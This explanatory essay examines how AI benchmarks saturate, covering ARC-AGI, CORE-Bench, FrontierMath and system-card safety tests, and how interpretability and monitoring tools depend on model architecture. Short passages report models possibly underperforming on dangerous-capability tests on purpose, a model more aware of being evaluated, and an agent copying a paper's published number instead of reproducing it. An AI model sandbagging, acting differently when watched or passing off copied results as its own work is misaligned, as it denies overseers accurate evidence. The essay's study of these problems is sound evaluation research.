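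The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. The team had no independent estimate of the highest achievable score, so they used the best score so far. The best model is therefore always at the ceiling, and the index measures only how close together the top models are. The top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and its index is 0.92. LiveBench, which its makers update regularly to limit contamination, has a higher index of 0.99, even though the best models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe LiveBench as stagnated.

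### Results for the 60 benchmarks

The team began with 190 benchmarks from 61 reports by major developers, published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had reasonably current leaderboards, then added others to fill gaps, such as tests in languages other than English. Of the final 60, 29 had a high or very high index, including 14 with a very high one.

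Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, but the trend was not statistically significant. The share with a high saturation index was 42.9% among benchmarks less than 24 months old and 54.5% among those more than 60 months old, and the average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60. In a regression of many properties together, age and test size had the most consistent effects. The result for size is less informative than it looks, because the index formula includes size.

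These figures are hard to reconcile with the steady monthly decay that the objection assumes. Suppose every benchmark starts out unsaturated and has the same probability of becoming saturated in any given month. For 42.9% to do so within 24 months, that probability would have to be at least 2.3%. For only 54.5% to do so after 60 months or more, it could be at most 1.3%. Perhaps some benchmarks saturate almost immediately while others last for years. The mismatch could also arise because developers stop reporting saturated benchmarks, which then never enter the sample. The groups are also small enough that chance could partly explain it.

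Akhtar and colleagues attribute the effect of age mainly to exposure, meaning that developers repeatedly optimise their models against the same benchmark. But AI has also had more time to improve since the older benchmarks were released. If exposure were the main cause, popular benchmarks should saturate sooner than neglected ones of the same age. After the team adjusted for age, neither citations (a correlation of 0.22, p = 0.12) nor appearances in developers' reports (0.05, p = 0.73) had a significant association with saturation. The high rate of saturation among the youngest benchmarks also suggests that growing capability matters, because developers have had little time to optimise against them. This evidence is inconclusive, because 60 benchmarks are too few to rule out a moderate effect of popularity, and the team acknowledges that its data do not identify the cause.

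When to build a test depends on why tests stop telling strong systems apart. If the cause is exposure, a lab can build a test early and keep it unused. If the cause is that systems are becoming more capable, even an unused test will go out of date, so building early makes sense only if the builders can make the test hard enough for future systems.

The paper's advice on private tests goes further than its data support. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks and warn developers not to rely on secrecy alone, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If keeping a test private halved its chance of saturating, from 50% to 25%, two or more of the four would still be saturated about a quarter of the time, so the study could easily miss even a benefit that large. All four were also in use, with published scores for several models, so the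 comparison is weak evidence about a test that a lab has never run.

The evidence for expert-written tests is a little better. They were less saturated than crowdsourced tests of similar age, but the crowdsourced tests were older on average, which makes the comparison difficult. Other features made no detectable difference to saturation, including whether a model chooses from a list of answers or writes its own. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also younger, averaging 33 months against 49.

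Akhtar and colleagues gave ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning tests, as an example of an expert-written benchmark that remained unsaturated despite long exposure. The next two versions show that this can change quickly.

### How long ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 lasted

The ARC Prize Foundation designs its tests to be easy for people and hard for AI. In ARC-AGI-2, a system has to work out the rule behind each visual puzzle from a few examples. The foundation announced the test and a competition on 24 March 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered that year and that the best score on the private test set was 24%. On 4 December 2026 the foundation announced that the best score had reached 91.25%. Four teams had passed the 85% needed for the grand prize, according to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

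That was just over 20 months after the launch, which is only a rough estimate of how long the test could tell strong systems apart. Competition entries have to run offline and with limited computing power, so commercial models may have reached the same level sooner. A best score of 91% also leaves some room for improvement.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games with no instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. When ARC Prize (2026) launched it on 25 March 2026, it put humans at 100% and the leading AI systems at 0.26%. Other sources put the best launch score as high as 0.50%, which is the figure *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) gives for Claude Opus 4.6. At the start of May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. On 3 September,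 162 days after the launch, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on how ARC Prize ran the test.

The starting scores were so low partly because of the scoring rule. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score for each level is the ratio of the human baseline's number of actions to the model's, squared and capped at 1. A model that completed every level but needed ten times as many actions as the baseline would score 1%. The baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, so most people would fall short of 100% too. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

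The two September scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on its earlier work.

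With the adapter, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six levels of reasoning effort, so the test could hardly separate them. With the Standard harness, the scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. Whether the test looks saturated for this model therefore depends on the harness.

ARC Prize reports both results but uses the Standard harness for like-for-like comparisons between companies. The adapter's result still counts as evidence of saturation, because its two settings are not specific to this test. OpenAI also uses them in ChatGPT and in its coding product, Codex. They raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. By contrast, The Decoder describes an experiment in which a harness hand-crafted for one known game raised Opus 4.6's score to 97.1% on that game but left it at 0% on an unfamiliar one.

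Competition entries had still not saturated ARC-AGI-3 by December. The winning team scored 72.56%, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the next two entries were 1.4 and 13.3 points behind, according to the winners' press release for ARC-AGI-2. So, depending on the harness and the systems tested, ARC-AGI-3 either lasted a little over five months or was still being used to rank systems after eight.

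When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every leading model scored below 1%, so the test could not rank them. A test that is too hard fails to separate models for the same reason as one that is too easy. Suppose that a model's chance of answering an item correctly follows a logistic curve, which rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again as ability grows. If two models of slightly different ability both score close to s on a test of n items, the difference between their scores is proportional to s(1 − s), and the noise is proportional to √(s(1 − s) / n). The number of items needed to separate them is therefore proportional to 1 / (s(1 − s)), which is about 25 times as large when the models score around 1% or 99% as when they score around 50%.

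A test aimed at future systems becomes more useful until those systems score around 50%, and then becomes less useful. It does not lose a fixed share of its usefulness each month from the day it is finished, which weakens the first premise of the objection as it applies to saturation. But this also makes building early a gamble on how hard the test should be, because the useful period can be short. The best reported score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in about four months, although part of the rise came from the change of harness.

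### Safety evaluations in the 2026 system cards

Developers publish a system card with each major model to report the tests they ran before release. Many of these tests measure dangerous abilities. If a model fails them, the developer can argue that it isn't capable enough to do serious harm. A model that passes may still be safe to release, but the developer needs other evidence of that.

In February 2026, Anthropic called all current benchmarks of hacking ability saturated and wrote that "we can no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression". According to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, an online analysis of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the model solved about 100% of Cybench tasks with 30 attempts at each, and 66% of CyberGym tasks with one attempt. "Saturated" describes Cybench better than CyberGym, where the model left a third of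 the tasks unsolved on a single attempt.

By September, Anthropic was using other tests. Its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results on ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber evaluations in the card, so these tests could still tell strong models apart. Anthropic had working replacements within seven months of calling the old tests saturated.

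Tests of autonomous AI research, which are closer to what a lab would need for checking research agents, seem to have been harder to replace. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists tasks such as training a language model and writing a compiler, a hard subset of SWE-bench Verified, and a survey about the company's own use of the model. In *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), the blogger Zvi complained that the autonomy evaluations had fully saturated, that Anthropic was relying on "vibes", and that he saw no sign of a fix. This is a critic's description, and he doesn't say when each test saturated.

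Comparisons with earlier models have partly replaced these tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (May 2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 based its overall conclusion on the judgement that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable one. Zvi describes a similar argument for Opus 5. Anthropic judged Opus 5 to be about as capable as the company's stronger Mythos model, which had not crossed the thresholds, and concluded that Opus 5 had not crossed them either. An index of general capability supported the comparison.

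This method lets a lab assess a new model without writing new tests, but only if it has already assessed the reference model well. It also can't clear a model that is more capable than every earlier one. The lab must then rely on expert judgement. Zvi recounts in *Claude Opus 4.6* that one Anthropic team evaluated specific capabilities of that model and another criticised the first team's findings. The findings then went to the officer responsible for the company's safety policy, and the chief executive made the final decision.

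OpenAI's framework sets "High" and "Critical" as successive thresholds of dangerous capability, and OpenAI has biology tests for each. Zvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that with the GPT-6.2 models in November 2026, scores fell slightly on the High-level tests and rose a little on the Critical-level ones. Harder tests prepared in advance can provide information when models outgrow the easier ones, though Zvi also worries that the models may be underperforming on purpose.

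Alignment tests need a different interpretation because developers want every model to score near the top. Akhtar and colleagues likewise regard benchmark saturation as good news if the test is valid and models have really mastered the task. But a model might also get a perfect score by recognising the test. OpenAI reported that the GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. The similar scores could therefore mean that its behaviour had not changed, or that it behaved better in tests than it would elsewhere.

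Anthropic used a different kind of evidence to revise its view of alignment risk. In the September card, it raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain how its models behave.

### Ranking agents and checking their research

A benchmark that no longer ranks models may still separate sound research from unsound. Suppose the same 400-item test measures whether a training method stops a model from flattering its users. Five methods from different agents score between 92% and 95%. The index is 0.86, so the test is highly saturated by Akhtar and colleagues' standard, and it cannot identify the best of the five. A sixth agent submits a method that doesn't work, and it scores 70%. The failure is easy to detect because the gap to the best method is about ten ordinary standard errors, and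 more than two even with the √n formula.

Saturation is a bigger problem for choosing between methods than for rejecting bad ones. When the top scores are close together, agents who choose by score are mostly choosing by luck. But a lab that only needs to reject methods that fail can keep using the test for as long as bad methods score badly.

That may not last, because agents will probably make fewer crude mistakes as they improve, and their remaining flaws may be ones the test's builders did not anticipate. Bowkis and colleagues expect the same when developers train agents on human approval. A flawed method might then score 93% and look like the others. The index would hardly change, because it depends only on the scores and not on whether the research is correct. A more useful measure would be the share of flawed results that pass the test, recalculated for each new generation of agents.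 To calculate it, a lab would need results it already knows to be flawed, from agents about as capable as the ones it wants to check.

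## What can be repaired or reused when a test has aged

The objection to building early assumes that a decayed component can't be repaired without a lot of work. If that is true of tests, a lab that writes one in 2026 and finds it saturated in 2028 has lost its work. CORE-Bench is a good case for checking this because its makers have published what they did after it saturated. It is also relevant to checking AI-generated alignment research, since it tests whether an AI agent can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data.

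### What a CORE-Bench task contains

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) has 270 tasks based on 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine, with three levels of difficulty for each paper. At the Hard level, the agent gets the code, the data and a file of instructions. It has to install the right software, work out which command to run, and answer questions about the output, such as how accurate a neural network was on its test data. It passes only if it answers every question about the paper correctly, and at least one question per paper is too open-ended to answer by guessing.

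The team ran each paper's code three times to set the right answers. They accepted any answer inside the 95% prediction interval, the range in which the result of another run should fall 95% of the time.

Checking whether a single paper reproduces can take hours, so the team chose papers from CodeOcean, a site where researchers publish code packaged with everything it needs to run. They started with 5,090 packages and kept only those that met ten criteria, such as running in under 45 minutes and giving nearly the same result each time. This made the test practical, but it also left only papers that reproduce. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticises this as a clear selection bias.

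The bias matters for checking research because an agent taking CORE-Bench never has to conclude that a result does not hold up, which a real checker would often have to do. Siegel and colleagues looked at 28 machine-learning papers from a 2022 reproducibility challenge, all with code and data available, and only 18 reproduced completely.

### How the test came to be "solved"

When the team released the benchmark in September 2024, the best agent scored 21% on the Hard level. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with CORE-Agent, the scaffold the team had written for the test. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, and it scored 78%.

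Carlini also reported grading errors, and the team confirmed errors in nine tasks. They read the agent's answers to eight of these and marked them correct. They removed the ninth because it needed a dataset from a web address that no longer worked. This raised the score to 95%, with two tasks failed. Sayash Kapoor announced the result on 3 December 2025 in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The test had lasted about 14 and a half months.

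The final rise from 42% to 95% came from the new scaffold, which added 36 points, and the regrading, which added 17, with no change to a better model. The scaffold didn't help every model. On the project's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, Claude Opus 4.1 scores 51% with CORE-Agent and 42% with Claude Code. A lab that watched only the standard scores would have thought in late November that the test was far from saturated. This makes it hard to date saturation, and any decay rate calculated from such dates would partly measure how hard people had tried.

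### Faults that weak agents never reached

After the regrading, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, searched the agents' logs for signs that a task had not measured what it was supposed to. A language model flagged suspicious runs, and the team read those runs and all the failures themselves. Of the 45 Hard tasks, 15 contained errors and 20 had shortcuts. Four had both, so 31 tasks were faulty.

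Seven of the 15 errors were in the grading. For example, the grader might reject an unrounded number because the answer key had a rounded one. Four tasks were impossible, three had unclear or mistaken questions, and one had the wrong answer in the key. The shortcuts let an agent answer without reproducing anything. One task was to name the label of the blue line in a plot, and an agent could guess the label because the plotting software assigns colours in a fixed order. In another, the agent only had to count rows in a data file that came with the paper.

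Nadgir and colleagues argue that such faults are hard to find before agents become strong. In 2024, agents often failed because they could not install compatible software versions, so they never got far enough to take a shortcut or to give a correct answer that the grader rejected. The team found one fault only because several agents gave answers that were marked wrong without making any visible mistake. The team's three original runs had agreed, but the answer changed when they ran the code twice more.

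The argument is convincing for that task but less so for others. A second person checking the answer key in 2024 could have noticed that it gave the lowest value on an axis when the question asked for the highest. Searching each paper's files for the expected answer would probably have found some of the shortcuts too. Strong agents made these faults easy to find, but people could have found some of them without agents.

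Even so, this is the best evidence for the objection's claim that people who build later will be better informed. Stronger models also helped to expose faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro. But most of the faults in the early test were there from the first day, so they don't show that it deteriorated with age. The clearest exceptions are the dead web address and a task whose answer changes with newer versions of Python.

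Newer tasks also weren't necessarily better. The team kept 29 of the 45 original tasks and ten of the 27 newer ones it considered, which it had written for a competition. It may have dropped some of the newer tasks for reasons other than faults, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### What the makers salvaged

Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 of the original tasks and edited 15. The corrected version, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks, including the ten newer ones. It was saturated as soon as they ran it, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring 100% and the next four agents each failing one task.

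The team also had a pool of 30 tasks written alongside the originals, apparently the private set that Kapoor had promised to open once an agent passed 80%. These tasks came mostly from other disciplines, so they could show whether agents had learned to reproduce papers in general or only the kinds in CORE-Bench. The team removed 12, edited eight and added six, which left 24. After further runs exposed more errors, the team removed another five and regraded one, leaving 19 tasks that cover engineering, physics, economics and computer science.

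Twelve agents scored between 84% and 100% on these tasks, and the team could not separate the top five statistically. That is a weak result, because there were only 19 tasks. The first and fifth agents were 10.5 points apart, and the method the team borrowed from Akhtar and colleagues treats any gap below about 29 points as possible noise. The high scores are more informative than the gaps, because they show that agents could do this work in unfamiliar fields.

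The study of 60 benchmarks left open whether a test saturates because developers keep optimising against it or because AI systems become more capable. Nobody had used the stored tasks to develop agents, yet agents nearly reached the ceiling when the team first opened them. Growing capability is the simpler explanation, although the papers and their code were public, so some of the material could have been in training data. A private test of ordinary difficulty will therefore age even if nobody uses it, at least as a way of ranking agents.

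The stored material shortened the rebuild because the team edited and replaced tasks instead of writing a whole new suite. Between 13 and 18 of the original 30 tasks remain in the final set, depending on how many of the last five tasks removed were originals. The paper came out in June, about six months after the December announcement, but that time included new experiments, so the repairs alone probably took less.

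### What a solved test says about checking research

People can use agents to check papers once the agents can reproduce papers reliably. A lab that has to review a large volume of AI-generated research can therefore treat a saturated reproduction test as a sign that agents can take over part of the work.

Nadgir and colleagues measured how much the agents help. They picked one result to reproduce from each of 20 papers, half in machine learning and half in social science. Five of the co-authors made 50 attempts, 25 alone and 25 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in its Codex scaffold. Papers were assigned at random, and each attempt was limited to three hours. Attempts without the agent took 2.11 times as long as those with it. The true difference is probably larger, because five of the manual attempts ran out of time and none of the assisted ones did. In 19 of the assisted attempts, the agent did everything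 after the initial setup on its own.

The study is small, and its participants knew which condition they were in and had an interest in the outcome. The machine-learning papers had all won awards, so they may be better documented than most. The team had no independently verified results to compare with, so they measured how fast people finished rather than how often they reached the right verdict.

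That last gap is serious for a lab that wants to rely on agents. In one CORE-Bench run, GPT-5.4 found that the links to its data were broken, so it searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. Scoring caught this only because it had copied the wrong number. A checker that copies its answer from the paper it is checking would confirm any error in that paper.

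The agents' own confidence doesn't help find such cases. In repeated runs they passed 93% of the time but gave an average confidence of 32%, and their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Their behaviour was more informative. They succeeded 95% of the time when they diagnosed a problem and fixed it directly, but 68% of the time when they gave up on the original code and rewrote it. A reviewer could start with the runs that contain a rewrite. This finding came from the saturated test, which is still useful for studying the errors of agents it can no longer rank.

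Reproduction is also the easier part of the job. Rerunning the code shows clearly whether it produces the reported number, but whether that number supports a claim about alignment is often a matter of judgment. REPRO-BENCH comes a little closer to testing that judgment, since agents must rate how well a social science paper's main findings reproduce, on a scale from 1 to 4. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* describes performance on it as still low.

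### FrontierMath's second version

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from experts and kept almost entirely private. It had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 research-level problems in Tier 4. According to Digital Applied (2026), each Tier 4 problem took a professor or postdoctoral researcher several weeks to develop. Replacing the test would therefore take a lot of expert work.

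Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose quickly. In July 2025, shortly after Epoch AI completed the tier, the best score was 6.3% (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. By September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated, a little over 14 months after completing it.

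Leakage does not seem to explain the rise in FrontierMath scores. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to part of it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI had access to and 55% of the rest, which is the opposite of what leakage would produce.

In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked them. The second version came out on 12 June, a month after the notice, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists the changes:

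| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

Errors affected 147 of the 350 problems (42%), but Epoch AI had to discard only 12. It did not publish how much effort the review took, and the review had begun before the notice. Still, correcting an existing problem must usually take far less time than the weeks of research behind a new one. The objection's premise that repair takes a lot of work looks wrong here.

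The correction also means that old and new scores are no longer directly comparable. Suppose that all 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 rejected correct answers. A perfect model would then have scored 62% on the old version. A model that scored 38% would have solved about 61% of the sound problems, so its score could rise to 61% without the model getting any better at mathematics. This is an extreme case, since some faults may not have affected the scoring. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reposts Epoch AI's own summary that scores went up and the rankings stayed broadly similar.

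Epoch AI dealt with this by rerunning some older models on the new version. It had done the same before on a smaller scale. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a problem whose wording contained a mistake. Epoch AI corrected the problem and gave it again to every model that had scored above 10% on the tier. Only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it.

A lab that checks alignment research would face the same task. If it approved a training method because the trained model scored 90% on an honesty test, and later found that a third of the questions were faulty, it would have to score the model again. It could do this only if it had kept the model, or at least its answers. Storing them is cheap, but the lab has to start before it knows which tests will turn out to be faulty.

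Epoch AI's next mathematics test reuses older material in a different way. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) selected 68 unsolved problems from a catalogue of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom started the catalogue in 2023, and it listed 652 unsolved problems (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*). An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% with a budget of $300 per problem. Since nobody knows the solutions, there is no answer key to leak or to contain mistakes. Few alignment questions can be checked mechanically, but the catalogue shows that material collected for one purpose can become a hard test for AI systems that did not exist when the collecting began.

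### When to retire a test

Whether an owner should repair an aged test or give it up depends on what has gone wrong with it. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, propose seven reasons to stop using a benchmark in whole or in part. Two of them are saturation and contamination, and the other five are:

- **Statistical bias.** The mix of answers is so unbalanced that a model can score well by always giving the most common one.
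- **Annotation errors.** Too many of the recorded answers are wrong.
- **Task obsolescence.** Nobody needs to know any more whether a model can do the task.
- **Invalidated assumptions.** The test relies on a simplification that no longer holds.
- **Semantic drift.** The meaning of the task or its labels has changed over time.

Partial retirement, which amounts to an update, is recommended when the fault is contamination or statistical bias. The test's owner can remove leaked items or rebalance the answers. For annotation errors, the choice between partial and full retirement depends on how many there are and where they occur. An audit of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, estimated that 6.5% of all questions contained errors, but found errors in 57% of the virology questions it examined, so an owner could drop virology and keep the rest. Obsolete tasks and invalidated assumptions usually call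 for full retirement, because correcting individual items won't help.

The framework sets no thresholds, and San Joaquin and colleagues mean it as guidance that should develop through precedent. They want owners, when they create a test, to number each version, appoint a contact person and plan for its retirement, including how to archive the data and code. They also want outside bodies to be able to retire a test, since developers have little incentive to drop a benchmark on which their own models look good.

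Nadgir and colleagues object to retiring a test just because its scores have saturated, and their results on reliability and cost support them. A test's owner can accept this and still retire the test for some uses while keeping it for others. CORE-Bench v1.1 can no longer show which agent reproduces papers best, but it can still show whether a cheaper agent does as well as an expensive one. GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, matched GPT-5.4 on a high setting at about 60% lower cost.

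Of the seven reasons, invalidated assumptions are the greatest threat to a test that a lab builds years ahead. The lab can fix questions with wrong answers one at a time, but it has to replace a test that assumes the wrong kind of research.

### Whether AI makes tests faster to build

The objection's last premise is that building tests later will take people less work because AI systems will do much of it. Tom Adamczewski, who builds tests at Epoch AI, guessed on its podcast that AI already makes him about twice as fast, but he stressed that he was very uncertain and that people are bad at estimating this. Greg Burnham, who also builds tests there, thought the speed-up was moderate for FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of unsolved research problems, because the bottleneck is thinking of a suitable problem and he didn't find AI systems very good at that. He also reviews every problem himself.

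These bottlenecks limit how much time faster labour can save. Suppose a test takes six months to build, with two months for ideas and review and four for engineering. It would take four months if AI doubled the speed of the engineering, and would still take two if AI made the engineering instant. More staff would help with some of the work. Adamczewski thought that three engineers would have greatly sped up his project, MirrorCode, on which he did most of the engineering.

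MirrorCode also began to age before it was finished. In this test, an AI system has to rebuild an existing program from its documentation and from experiments with a working copy, without seeing the source code. Adamczewski expected it to be very hard, but models saturated many of the early tasks while he was still developing it. He could choose larger programs in response, because the same setup works for programs with a hundred lines or millions of lines. If he had needed to redesign the test each time, he would have lost much more work.

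Burnham advises giving a model a few sample tasks by hand before building anything around them. He sees some risk in any test that needs six months of infrastructure before it can produce one sample. But he doesn't consider a test wasted if it is saturated on release, because it replaces a vague impression of what models can do with a measurement.

Cheaper AI labour is a weaker reason to wait than it appears, because it also makes repairs cheaper. Epoch AI used AI to find errors in FrontierMath, and Nadgir and colleagues used it to search the logs of CORE-Bench. In both cases people had to confirm what the AI flagged, but they had the old problems to work from. A lab that starts late would have the same AI labour but would still have to write the problems.

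## How far analysis tools depend on a model's architecture

Anyone can give a mathematics problem to any AI system, regardless of how the system works internally. Many analysis tools are less portable because they rely on a model's internal activity or written reasoning, and developers can change both in the next model. People who object to building these tools early argue that such changes could make them outdated.

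### Four levels of dependence

How much of a tool survives a new model depends on what the tool relies on.

| The tool relies on | Example | What makes it fail | What people must redo |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model's weights | Sparse autoencoder; activation probe (a small classifier that looks for one pattern in internal activity) | A newly trained model, and sometimes fine-tuning | Collect new activity, train the tool again, check its labels |
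| A family of architectures | Methods that read a transformer's layers | A design that lacks those parts or uses them differently | Redesign the method, then train the tool |
| Readable reasoning | Chain-of-thought monitor | A model that writes down less of its reasoning | Measure again how much the monitor catches, and find other evidence |
| Behaviour alone | Behavioural audits, for example with the auditing tool Petri | A model that recognises the test | Write new scenarios |

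Whenever a lab wants to check a new model, perhaps every few months, it has to repeat a known procedure on the new weights. New families of architectures are rarer, since the transformer dates from 2017, but adapting the tools to one may require new research. It is therefore hard to give these tools a half-life in months, because they lose value suddenly when a developer releases a model, by an amount that depends on what the developer changed.

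### Training a sparse autoencoder

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, its activation, and every layer of the network alters that list. Single numbers in the list are hard to interpret because the model spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder describes the activation as a sum of a few directions, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. The standard recipe, as Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, set it out, has a simple mathematical core. With the labelling of features added, the procedure is:

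1. Choose a layer, run the model on a large body of text, and record the activation x, a list of n numbers, at each token.
2. Encode x as a much longer list of M feature values, h = σ(W_E x + b_E). In the simplest version, σ replaces negative numbers with zero.
3. Try to rebuild the activation from those features, x̂ = W_D h + b_D.
4. Adjust W_E, W_D, b_E and b_D to reduce the loss ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁. The squared term penalises poor reconstruction. The other term penalises the total activity of the features, so that only a few are active at once, and λ sets the balance.
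5. Label the features. A language model looks at the tokens that activate a feature most strongly and describes what they have in common. A separate model then uses the description to predict which new texts will activate the feature, and its accuracy is the feature's interpretability score.

Each column of W_D is a direction in the activation space of one layer of one model, and another model may use a different direction for the same concept. Suppose a second model does the same computation with its internal coordinates rotated, so that its activations are x′ = Qx. The first model's autoencoder would fail on x′. Someone who knew Q could repair it without retraining by encoding with W_E Qᵀ and multiplying the decoder's output by Q. The loss would stay the same, because rotation doesn't change lengths. But models from separate training runs differ by more than a rotation, and nobody knows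 the exact correspondence between them, so a lab normally trains a new autoencoder.

Rebuilding sparse autoencoders for a new model can take a lot of computing power. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemma Scope, Google's suite of autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, took about 20% of the computing power that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. It also estimates that labelling the features again for the two-billion-parameter Gemma model alone would take about half a million requests to a language model. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and is small by current standards, so a large developer could do this for a few models, but an academic group probably couldn't do it for each new release.

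### Reuse after compression and fine-tuning

A lab doesn't always have to retrain its analysis tools when a model changes. Gupte and colleagues removed half the weights from the main matrices of two transformers, GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, choosing weights that were small or received weak input. Autoencoders trained on the full models still worked on the compressed ones, with slightly worse performance overall. On some measures they did better than autoencoders trained on the compressed models. One score measures how well a model's predictions hold up when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the real activation, and 1 is perfect. For the attention output in one layer of Gemma, the old autoencoder scored 0.852 and one trained on the compressed model scored 0.824. This may be because Google trained the old autoencoder more thoroughly.

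Fine-tuning, unlike compression, is meant to change a model's behaviour. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether autoencoders trained on a base model still work after the model is fine-tuned. They used Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which refines a whole text in steps instead of writing it one token at a time. They trained autoencoders on six layers of the base model and on the same layers of a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. Then they inserted both sets into the fine-tuned model and measured how much its loss rose. The two sets performed almost identically in five of the layers, but in the deepest layer the base model's autoencoder raised the loss much more than the other while the model was following instructions.

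That exception is a problem for checking alignment research, because a lab usually wants to know what a training method changed, and the old tool was least accurate where instruction tuning had changed the model most. Both experiments mainly measured how well the autoencoder rebuilds activations. A feature labelled "flattery" in the base model might respond to something else after fine-tuning, even if the reconstruction score stayed good. The lab would have to retest the labels it relies on, though it could skip most of the autoencoder's training.

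Another option is to analyse only what fine-tuning changed. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) compared a mathematics model with a version that other developers had fine-tuned to reason at length. The researchers kept the base model's MLPs, the blocks in each layer that process every token separately, and took the rest of the model from the fine-tuned version. Beside each MLP, they trained a sparse network to supply the difference between its output and that of the fine-tuned MLP, using about 380 million tokens of reasoning text.

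The base model's most likely next token differed from the fine-tuned model's 39.2% of the time. Copying over everything except the MLPs reduced this to 28.5%, and adding the adapters reduced it to 9.2–13.6%, depending on how many features could be active. The adapters typically recovered 50–90% of the gain in accuracy on reasoning benchmarks. Only about 8% of the sampled features related directly to reasoning. The team traced the use of words such as "wait" to 2.4% of the features, and removing those features more than halved answer length, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks.

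A lab could use such adapters to check a claim that a training method removed an unwanted behaviour. The adapters miss changes in other parts of the network, such as attention, and they don't explain the base model. That explanation has to come from an earlier analysis, so the older work keeps some value.

### Moving to another kind of model

Diffusion language models are a useful test because they generate text differently from standard language models. During training, a program masks a random share of the tokens and the model learns to restore them. To generate text, the model starts with masked tokens, predicts all of them, masks some again and repeats the process.

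Wang and colleagues had to redesign two parts of the usual method for a diffusion model. The first was training the autoencoders. An ordinary model sees all the text up to the current token, but a diffusion model sees text with gaps, so they trained one kind of autoencoder on the masked positions and another on the visible ones. The second was steering, in which researchers add a feature's direction to the activations to push the output towards a concept. Researchers steer an ordinary model during a single left-to-right pass. In the diffusion model, Wang and colleagues added the direction at each of 30 refinement steps and had to choose whether to steer every position or only the masked ones.

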